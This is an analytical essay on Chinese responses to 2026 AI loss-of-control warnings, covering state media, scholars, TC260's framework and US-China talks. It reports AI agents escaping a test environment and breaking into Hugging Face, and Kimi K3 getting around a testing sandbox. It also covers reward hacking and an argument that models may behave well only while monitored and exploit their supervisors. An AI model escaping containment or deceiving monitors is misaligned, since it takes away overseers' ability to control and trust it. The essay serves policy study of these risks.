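On 14 September Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson who had confirmed the AI talks in May, dismissed the call for a slowdown as "fearmongering." *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that state media called it a "Cold War playbook." *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) says Amodei's essay also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. This made the reply easy, because Chinese readers were hearing that everyone should slow down from someone who thought their country was on the wrong side.

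Their suspicion has some logic. If American and Chinese developers slowed down by the same amount, the Americans would keep their lead. China would also have to trust that American laboratories had slowed. Someone could object to the remedy on these grounds and still believe everything Coxon said about the danger. The charge of "fearmongering" goes further, because it implies that the danger is exaggerated.

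The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported on 10 September that three Anthropic researchers feared runaway AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, was headlined "Doomsday Warning" and included the researchers' caveat that the threat was not imminent. The newspaper did not mock the researchers, but it attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic.

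Other Chinese outlets took the warnings seriously. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm") explained Pachocki's essay at length. It said that engineers used to write software rule by rule, but people who train large models are more like gardeners in a greenhouse and can't fully explain what grows. It also said that monitoring is getting harder because a model's written reasoning is increasingly mixed up with its tool use, its exchanges with people and its work with thousands of other agents, and developers struggle to keep that record free of outside influence. The article concluded that humans may well be losing their understanding and control of AI.

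*迎接被深度"去权"的未来* (2026) ("Welcoming a Future of Deep Disempowerment"), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, was more suspicious of the people giving the warnings. It noted that 10 percent was one person's guess, and that Silicon Valley gains by presenting itself as the only safe guardian of a dangerous technology. But it argued that even readers who rejected the probabilities could hardly go on treating the threat as outsiders' science fiction, because the warnings now came from people who built the models and people whose job was to restrain them.

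The two articles show that the government answered a proposal with the charge of "fearmongering". They also show that Chinese editors were still free to report the danger behind the proposal, but neither article is evidence of what governance scholars thought.

### Chen Yixin on American models

The day before Guo spoke, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay in a cybersecurity journal affiliated with the CAC. He described six categories of AI risk, which Lee calls an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security apparatus. Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use synthetic audio and video, and automated accounts, for "public-opinion warfare," and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread fast enough to cause unrest. He then turned to cyberattacks that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information.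 According to the Straits Times column, the essay does not mention human extinction.

Chen also saw two American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chen feared large-scale harm, but from whoever controls the models. One day before the foreign ministry accused Americans of spreading fear, Chen accepted the American companies' view of how powerful their products were.

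Chen's remedy was stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology. Li Yan of CICIR, the think tank under his ministry, had similarly argued in June that Mythos showed China urgently needed its own technology. Domestic models might help defend Chinese power grids against American models, but they would do nothing about a Chinese model that escaped its developers' control. In a report on the eve of the May summit, CICIR had listed loss of control over AI among the dangers, going further than Chen did in September.

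Lee argues that the two countries are having different debates. Americans weigh safety against speed, debating how fast developers should advance before anyone can evaluate and secure their models. In China, Lee writes, the tension is between control and speed. The security ministry and the CAC worry that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's control over information and social order. The economic planners and the industry ministry want AI adopted quickly, with a target of more than 70 percent use of smart devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

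Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, but the account fits what visitors heard from companies and regulators in Shanghai that summer. It describes ministries better than scholars. Lee acknowledges that a smaller Chinese community works on frontier risk, but judges that it has far less institutional authority. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he repeatedly calls for human control of AI. An AI that always obeys the Party would satisfy the security ministry but might still alarm Zeng Yi, who wants people in general to keep making their own decisions.

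### Version 3.0 of the safety framework

On 14 September, the same day as Guo's rebuke, the government released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The release came at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260, the standards committee that produced the earlier versions, had written in 2024 that nobody could rule out AI seizing control, and in 2025 that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the new version warns that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" and says that whether this could exceed human control demands attention and vigilance.

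TC260 still treats loss of control as an open question, but it now describes the acceleration that could lead to it as observable. Gao Wen and colleagues wrote about this idea, recursive self-improvement, in 2021, and Zheng Nanning raised it in Shanghai in July 2025.

Two weeks after the release, 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Pachocki published a paper on the same process. Jeong (2026) reports figures from the paper in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* ("The Era When AI Develops AI"). At Anthropic, AI wrote less than 10 percent of the code that developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with only human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. The researchers expect AI to take over most complex AI research projects within two years. Progress that once took years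 might then take months, which they call an "intelligence explosion." In the worst case, they say, loss of control could end in human extinction.

A gradual trend is easier to govern than a sudden leap because regulators can measure it. The 22 researchers want companies to report how much of their research they have automated. They also want regulators to station inspectors inside companies, and they want a way to reduce or suspend development that fails safety standards. Reuters notes that China has not proposed resident inspectors, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Chinese companies also publish little that would show how far the trend has gone. Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but keeps the results private.

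Chinese regulators had done more about agents. The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behavior by an agent, and at recovering from it. They also named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

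Thorbecke thinks the government clearly meant version 3.0 for Western readers because it also appeared in English. That is weak evidence, since the first version also had an official English text in 2024. The regulator released version 3.0 during a domestic event, as it had version 2.0. The September warnings did not prompt the regulator to take up the subject either. For the CAC's recognition of loss-of-control and biological risks, Lee cites a Chinese news report from 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned, and Concordia AI put the same two risks in the headline of its 10 September newsletter. The July incident and the coming summit are more plausible influences.

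### What two Tsinghua scholars wanted from the Washington summit

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. That day two researchers at Tsinghua's CISS described what the talks might achieve, in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao said the two countries compete over chips, computing power, models and export controls, but both face AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and the risk of losing control over AI agents.

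In May, Sun mentioned loss of control only in passing, as one of several shared dangers. In September, it was one of three risks listed in a reporter's summary of his remarks, and he tied it to agents, the kind of system that had escaped in July. Sun may have named other risks that the reporter left out, but a short summary would be unlikely to include one he considered minor.

Sun's proposals had also become more practical. In May he had written mainly about nuclear command and the red lines that governments might agree on. Now he wanted the two governments to name the departments responsible for AI risk, set up regular channels, decide which incidents require notification, and bring officials and technical experts together. He pointed out that several departments in each country would have to coordinate. This is a sensible place to start, because mismatched delegations had helped to limit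 the 2024 Geneva talks.

The hardest item on Sun's list is deciding what counts as an incident. If an agent leaves its test environment but does no damage, a government that reports it reveals something about its companies' most advanced work, but one that stays silent may look as if it was hiding an attack. Notification also depends on someone noticing the incident. The Chinese science writer Fang Shimin (2026) writes in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How Dangerous Is AI Really?") that in July OpenAI's staff did not know what their model had done until Hugging Face told them. Washington could not have warned Beijing about the escape before then.

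Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army, gave a different reason for talking. He said people understand AI's benefits well but its possible harms much less, and that this uncertainty can heighten fear. He thought the two leading AI countries had a responsibility to discuss the risks and, if possible, develop common rules. He also proposed a way to communicate in an AI crisis, with clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

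Zhou's argument holds whether or not AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If the danger is real, the two countries can prepare for it, and if it is exaggerated, talking should calm them down. Both governments can therefore accept his proposal easily, but it is poor evidence of how worried he is. He praised China's open-source technology and its help for developing countries, and the newspaper doesn't report him saying anything about restricting either.

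Neither man discusses extinction or Amodei's slowdown in the article. A state newspaper was unlikely to print a quarrel about either on the day of a state visit. But Sun could argue for his measures without accepting the American forecasts. Even a fairly small chance of an agent attacking another country's hospitals would be reason enough to decide in advance who should answer the phone.

The summit produced something close to what the scholars had asked for. According to Lee, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," which was to meet next by November. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not mean the talks are about machines smarter than people. Xiao Qian had proposed a similar incident channel in May. The scholars may have influenced the agreement,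 or they may have known what diplomats were already discussing.

Neither government agreed to slow AI development. Trump had written before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," and claimed China took the same view. Xi called for jointly preventing misuse and for keeping AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) presented the meeting as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders' language did differ, but Xi did not ask Chinese developers to slow down either.

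Thorbecke doubts that the new channel will do much. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon tried to use a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. A hotline is also used only after something has gone wrong. Thorbecke would rather have companies and researchers share information directly and earlier.

The balloon episode strongly supports the conditions that Sun and Zhou wanted, because a line that either side can ignore is least likely to work when relations are bad. The second objection matters less if an accident is misread, as in Xiao's scenario, than if the threat is an engineered pathogen or a model that has already copied itself abroad.

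### Whether Chinese models are dangerous yet

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, had another explanation for the gap between the two countries' debates. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could feel the risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

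Taken literally, this advice means moving closer to a danger in order to measure it. It also suits the interests of a company that sells the chips Chinese developers would use to speed up. Xu's observation about experience is more reasonable, because people do take a danger more seriously after their own systems have misbehaved, and several of the American warnings followed the July escape.

By then, however, Chinese developers had cause for concern about their own models. Reuters reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox of the British AI Security Institute. Thorbecke, citing the American firm Frontier Security, also describes K3 exploiting a sandbox loophole during cybersecurity tests. In a recent DeepSeek paper, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn that the behavior of agents can be "untrustworthy." In October Concordia AI's newsletter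 covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from "reward hacking," or finding ways to score well without doing the task. The same issue reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department.

These incidents are less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they contradict the July commentary on Qiushi's website that blamed the American approach to regulation for AI getting out of control. They also weaken Xu's premise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners don't realize how far along China is in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If so, foreigners who search Chinese papers for the usual English terms will underestimate both the work and any worry about it.

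On 2 October, Fang Shimin wrote that anyone who expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity has read too much science fiction, since today's AI has no real intelligence. But he considered loss of control a real and growing danger that could bring a major disaster because, he argued, companies want models to program and improve their successors without people making the decisions, and a system that evolves by itself could become uncontrollable. He also repeated a joke by Hugging Face's chief executive, who had compared AI developers warning about AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming.

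Fang accepts that a self-improving system could escape control and keep getting more powerful, so he needs a reason why the damage would stop short of extinction. His claim that current AI lacks real intelligence is not such a reason, because he expects the disaster to come from what such systems can do.

### Arguments in the Party press in November

On 5 November Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper for intellectuals, published *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need?") (Fan, 2026), an essay by Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a cybersecurity center under the industry ministry. Fan responds both to people who call for a "pause" and to those who celebrate each new benchmark score. Both groups, Fan writes, argue about how capable AI should become and how fast. Fan says the first question should be whether people can observe a general-purpose system once it enters society, trace what it did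 and restrain it, and that if they cannot, every gain in ability only increases the risk.

Fan reasons that agents with access to other systems can change them, unlike chatbots, whose mistakes stay in the conversation. An agent's error may pass from one system to the next until nobody can tell where it began, so regulators have to examine the agent's whole sequence of actions. Fan's example is online advertising, where reviewers have begun to follow a campaign from the ad view to the click to the purchase. Approving each ad separately would miss fraud that is visible only across all three stages.

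Fan then rejects the most common answer, which is to build AGI first and manage it with guardrails and adversarial tests. Fan argues that a model may detect that it is being monitored and behave well only during that time. A model that learns to exploit flaws in its training rewards may also learn to exploit the people and programs supervising it. Defenders also have to block every route of attack, because an attacker needs only one. Fan wants safety built into the system's structure, like the load-bearing parts of a building, and calls this non-negotiable.

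Fan's position is stricter than the essay's mild title suggests. Pachocki had just admitted that no laboratory could align and monitor its models well enough for sustained scaling. If Fan's condition is as firm as written, developers should not deploy AGI until somebody has solved that problem, which amounts to a pause of unknown length on deployment. Fan presents the condition as a rule for what counts as usable AGI, and so avoids siding with the Americans who wanted to slow down. This framing allowed Fan, an industry ministry researcher, to make one of the strongest arguments for restraint in the Chinese press that autumn, seven weeks after the foreign ministry had rejected an American one.

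Writers in Qiushi disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The magazine published the warning about human survival that *Trump on superintelligence* reported, but on 16 November it also published an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping, who sees AI as far less threatening. In *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* (Zhou, 2026) ("In the Age of AI, Our Mental Powers Are More Precious"), he asks whether AI is a machine or a new species that nature has created through human hands. He thinks the answer depends on whether AI is conscious, and he sees no clear sign that it is or will be. People supply its data, computing power and algorithms, so he considers it a machine.

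Zhou then argues that AI can't make revolutionary discoveries, because it accepts the consensus even when the consensus is wrong. He imagines an AI in Galileo's time insisting that the sun goes around the earth and finding Galileo guilty. But Guancha had reported in September on systems that overturn mathematical conjectures, which a machine that only repeated the consensus could not do. Zhou ends with Marx's idea that real freedom begins where necessary labor stops, and hopes that AI will give people time for work they enjoy.

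As an argument about catastrophe, Zhou's reliance on consciousness has the same weakness as Yang Jianlei's June essay, since a system can do great harm without being conscious. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, has made this point about agents. *前沿AI以后发展成超级智能，真的会反噬人类生存吗？* (2026) ("If Frontier AI Becomes Superintelligent, Will It Really Turn on Humanity?"), an article on Sina, reports his argument that an agent able to plan for itself may give its goal more weight than its constraints. It would then treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it or resist. The publisher labels the article as AI-generated, so it is a poor source for Fang's exact words.

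Zhou Guoping is a philosopher known for essays on how to live, and he was writing mainly about education, so his essay is not evidence that AI governance scholars had become calmer. He also concludes that people must take responsibility for what AI does because AI has no conscience, and Zeng Yi would accept that conclusion. Qiushi's editors printed Zhou's case that AI is only a machine in the same month as a warning about survival, so readers should be cautious about treating one article in the journal as the leadership's view.

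### Liability, standards and thresholds

In an opinion on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court meanwhile decided that providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary says that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have relative to users. A company that sells an autonomous agent would thus find it harder to blame the customer. Liability applies only after damage is done and depends on a working court, so it gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents but does not address the scenario in TC260's framework.

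Broader rules may follow. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on wider AI legislation, which the legislature had not treated as urgent a year earlier. On 4 November AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written digest of news reports, described planned safety standards that would cover AI from development to use, partly because of concern that AI could escape human control. Officials had given no timetable, and it is not yet clear whether the standards will require anything that TC260's voluntary framework does not.

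The 2026 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen also produced a report on frontier AI, subtitled "Risk Perception and Collaborative Governance." Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the conference's 2025 report, which called for international rules for halting the deployment of dangerous models. The new report, as quoted in Sina's article, recommends dangerous-capability tests and adversarial testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that operators keep the ability to take over from the system, limit its functions, return it to an earlier version or shut it down.

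The word "thresholds" (阈值) is notable in a Chinese text because CnAISDA's founders had left it out of the Chinese version of their program in February 2025. But a threshold works only if the test behind it is reliable, and a model that disguises itself under monitoring, a risk Fan warned of in November, could stay below the threshold until after its release.

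## How far published statements can show a change of view

Almost everything outsiders know about these scholars' fears comes from texts the scholars chose to publish. Their warnings can become more or less prominent even if their views stay the same. The audience may change, the political limits on what they can say may shift, foreign readers may translate different people, or there may be more summits where scholars are asked for their opinions.

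### Speaking to foreigners

On 29 April 2026 Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined US Senator Bernie Sanders for a discussion called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation." According to MIRI, Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, or a practical way to do it. Existential threat was already the subject of the discussion, so the event is better evidence that Zeng is willing to repeat his view to Americans than that the view was growing stronger.

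The governance scholars' most serious statements come from a few such settings. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's periodic survey of the field, found eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two were mainly about frontier safety, and Xue and Fu Ying signed their strongest warnings at one of those, IDAIS.

Chinese scientists had also warned the elite at home well before DeepSeek released R1. In late 2023 Gao Wen wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, noting the risk that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity." Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body.

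There is much less domestic evidence from before 2025 for the governance scholars. Xue's school posted a Chinese translation of the 2024 *Science* paper, but the clearest early warning that one of these scholars wrote alone, in Chinese and for Party readers, is Lu Chuanying's essay of February 2025. Zhou Hui's followed later that year. These scholars may have become more worried around then, or they may only have started to publish in China the kind of warnings their colleagues had been signing abroad.

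### Writing within limits

On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post about living alongside superhuman AI. Liu imagined two futures, communism and a world in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Partway through describing the first, Liu broke off, writing, "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise." The post went viral, and Irene Zhang (2026) quotes it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

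Liu is an engineer, not a governance scholar, but the remark shows a decision that writers usually hide. Liu stopped while speculating about communism. The danger of AI was not the reason, and the post goes on to describe a "cruel arms race" among developers. A scholar who leaves out a topic may likewise be avoiding a sensitive subject related to it.

Chinese scholars probably can't publish some fears about AI. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and Party language, cites Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI's potential to help authoritarian governments shape public opinion among its catastrophic risks. Chinese law professors could hardly write that about China, so published texts can't show how many of them worry about it.

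Scholars also risk little by giving warnings that match official language, so these warnings are weaker evidence of a change of view. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments," in a passage MIRI reproduces. A scholar who asked for human control in 2026 was repeating wording that the state had approved three years earlier. Statements that go beyond the official line, such as Zeng's advice to slow down, are more informative.

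Few people in this field work outside state-linked institutions. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money." Foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and since 2023 the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. An expert who wanted to break with the official view would have few other places to work.

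Ambition can also distort what scholars say. Logogram thinks that some Chinese experts may talk about AI safety largely to join a supposed global class of farsighted visionaries, and suspects this most of those whose interest is recent and shallow. On that view, a first warning from someone new to the subject deserves less weight than one from Zeng, who has warned repeatedly.

### Who picks the quotations

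Much of what English readers know about this debate since 2025 has come through Concordia AI, which is helping to build the field it reports on. In a conflict-of-interest note in *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia says that it hosts forums, advises on policy and has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It adds that none of those fees were for the report and that no government or political group funds it. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, said in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Concordia also sits on standards committees and helps leading laboratories write safety frameworks.

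Concordia does publish disappointing findings. It noted in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the 2025 emergency guidelines barely touched on frontier risks, and it found little sign in its 2024 report that top leaders were focusing on them. Its omissions are more likely to distort the picture. If a law professor writes ten articles about copyright and one about catastrophe, foreign readers will know the professor for the one about catastrophe.

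Other trackers have similar interests. Safe AI Forum, which published *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. Nearly all of the twelve entries in MIRI's memo come from international settings such as the UN, Davos and the Bletchley summit. The memo also makes a small error that matters for establishing the order of events. It dates the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025, four months too late, and so places Andrew Yao's warning of 24 June "not long after" the founding.

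The trackers also overlap, because two apparently separate assessments of Chinese thinking probably share an author. *Introducing Logogram* is signed only "Karson", who is most likely Karson Elmgren, a coauthor of the main studies of CnAISDA.

### More occasions to speak

Half of the twelve posts on Concordia AI's newsletter page from 22 May to 29 October 2026 have a conference, a summit or the US-China talks in their headlines. Such events give scholars and editors a reason to publish, so the summits of May and September 2026 would have produced more articles about AI risk even if nobody's opinion had changed.

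Another example is a Qiushi article of 16 November 2026, which warned that an AI going through an "intelligence explosion" might pursue aims people never intended, and that humanity might not survive. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan knows of no stronger warning about existential risk in a publication of such standing. jacquesthibs also notes that the article does not call for slowing down. Three days after it appeared, Xi met Trump at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The journal may have been preparing readers for the meeting, replying to the American warnings of September, or giving its own view.

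Comparing the same event from year to year removes part of this problem. Shanghai's 2025 World AI Conference, the first after DeepSeek's breakthrough, held only one more forum on AI safety and governance than the 2024 conference.

### Counting papers instead of quotations

Concordia's reports also count research. The series began in October 2023 with a study of about 160 pages. According to the summary in *new report on the state of ai safety in china*, it found that China had powerful tools for governing AI but was not using them against frontier risks. Further editions followed in 2024, 2025 and July 2026. EconoTimes gives the latest figures:

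| Period | Frontier safety papers per month | Key research groups in the nearest edition |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | About 31 |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It included only work on large models or on AI for science, and sorted it into technical subjects such as alignment, resistance to attack and tests for dangerous abilities. A group counted as "key" if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers. Concordia had made this standard stricter since 2023, so the number of key groups fell even though research grew.

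Assuming the later editions count papers in the same way, output has risen almost tenfold in three years. The effect of DeepSeek is harder to see. Output grew fastest in percentage terms before R1, when the monthly average more than doubled in about half a year, but fastest in absolute terms after June 2025, when it rose by about two papers a month each month. The last two figures are also for single months, which conference deadlines can raise or lower.

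An increase in papers does not necessarily mean that scholars have become more afraid. Alignment, the largest subject in 2024, includes making a model do what its user wants, which also helps sell products. At about that time, China's main science foundation began taking applications for projects on aligning AI with human values, and new grants lead to more papers whatever the applicants think. The total number of Chinese AI papers may also have grown just as fast.

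The counts also leave out governance scholars, because a legal article by Zhou Hui or an essay by Xiao Qian fits none of Concordia's categories. A better measure would be the share of AI articles in the main Chinese law and international relations journals that discuss catastrophe, year by year. A share would correct for the growing interest in AI, and including every article would mean that researchers did not have to choose which statements to quote. They would still have to read each article, because *anquan* can refer to several different dangers.

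Opinion polls do not provide a before-and-after measure of scholars' views either. In March 2024 the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. It did not make clear what "loss of control" meant, and more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. Tse mentions a survey after ChatGPT's release in which the public saw a possible existential risk but considered it largely controllable, and a later one in which about 80 percent of students expected AI to do more good than harm. These polls asked different people different questions, and none sampled governance scholars.

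Company practice can also be measured. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a study by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and nine of those had results published by launch. Companies may test in private, and a single figure for the whole period can't show a trend. Even so, the scholars' warnings had evidently not made publishing safety tests normal in Chinese companies.

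### Why outside observers disagree

Foreign observers reach different conclusions partly because they study different people. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, look mainly at CnAISDA and its members, and see real intent that has met institutional obstacles. Their best evidence is that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the British AI Security Institute's software to test Chinese and foreign models for severe dangers, technical work that a public relations exercise would not need. The obstacles include CnAISDA's lack of staff and money. In addition, the US government put a CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of AI, on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which discourages Americans from working with it.

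Calling something an "obstacle" implies that someone is trying to overcome it. Beijing could give CnAISDA a budget whenever it wanted, but it has little reason to if it mainly needs a voice abroad. Elmgren and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe frontier safety as a secondary priority for China. Their account therefore fits the founders better than the state.

One of their warning signs is also open to dispute. They write that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of Chinese safety commitments. A reader commented below the article that the document was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had already reported on how it carried out the first round. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence is a weak warning sign.

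Colville looks at regulators and companies and finds that "safety" in China mainly means Party control. The national standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge contributed to the standard. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programs, two gave only a stock answer about government policy.

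Colville's essay is strong evidence of what Chinese law enforces. Graylin and colleagues heard much the same about regulators in Shanghai, and Lee adds that breaching the content rules threatens a Chinese developer's business sooner than any dangerous capability does. But a government can fear both dissent and AI escaping human control, and TC260, the committee that wrote the content standard, also wrote China's most explicit warnings about loss of control. The essay is a good reason not to read a company's safety pledge as a promise about catastrophic risk, but it is weak evidence of what Xue or Zeng believes.

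MIRI is more hopeful. Its best recent evidence is Xi's speech of July 2026, which in the official English text calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." The Chinese text also mentions loss of control, so Xi was not saying this only to foreigners. But most of the entries in MIRI's memo are offers to talk or to build institutions under the UN. China gives up little by making such offers, and a government might make them only to gain influence. The memo shows that China is willing to discuss the danger, but not that its officials or scholars fear it.

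Logogram examines three scientists and finds their concern reasonable but loosely worked out. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. In 2025 he said the right response to danger was to build better defenses, not to slow the technology, but he gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the letter. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants developers to move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but Logogram finds that the lab's main model in that project uses fairly standard training. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua used "lost control" very broadly in 2022 when he said people had already lost control of still-rudimentary machines.

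A change of view is hard to detect when the views are vague. Huang may have shifted from restraint to defense, or he may have made two remarks that he never tried to reconcile. The governance scholars are less vague, and they often describe their remedies more precisely than the danger. Zhou Hui, for example, describes his "safety valve" much more specifically than he describes superintelligence.

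### Comparing Chinese and English texts

One way to separate conviction from messaging is to compare the hazard, its severity and the remedy in Chinese and English texts that the same author wrote on the same subject in the same months. A warning that appears only in English is probably meant for foreign readers. That explanation is much weaker if the Chinese text is as grave as the English one.

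CnAISDA's founding document is the closest match, because the same people issued the Chinese and English versions for the same event. Both mention existential risk, but only the English version includes a call for early-warning thresholds. The founders thus described the danger as gravely to Chinese readers as to foreigners, but in Chinese they softened the measure that could have constrained Chinese developers. Because they wrote as a group, the document can't show what any one founder would have written alone.

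Zeng's statements allow a looser comparison. The extinction warning he gave the UN Security Council in English in 2023 is almost the same as the one a Chinese news site used as a headline in July 2026. He was no milder three years later or before a Chinese audience. However, he is the scholar most likely to be this consistent, so the result can't be extended to his colleagues.

In March 2024 Xue told Chinese officials and foreign executives that international bodies overlap and may contradict one another. Two years later, on the panel with Sanders, he told Americans that agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be." MIRI was looking for signs of alarm, so it would probably have quoted something starker if he had said it. Xue seems to talk about governance in much the same way at home and abroad, and to mention extinction mainly in statements he signs with scientists.

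The essays by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Lu Chuanying that Tsinghua's CISS published in both languages in June 2026 would suit the same test. But even if the two versions matched perfectly, that would not prove sincerity, because an author can tell every audience the same thing without believing it. Statements that carry some risk for the author are stronger evidence. Zhou Hui had little to gain abroad from proposing his safety valve in a Chinese journal, and the proposal could have annoyed Chinese developers and the ministries that support them.
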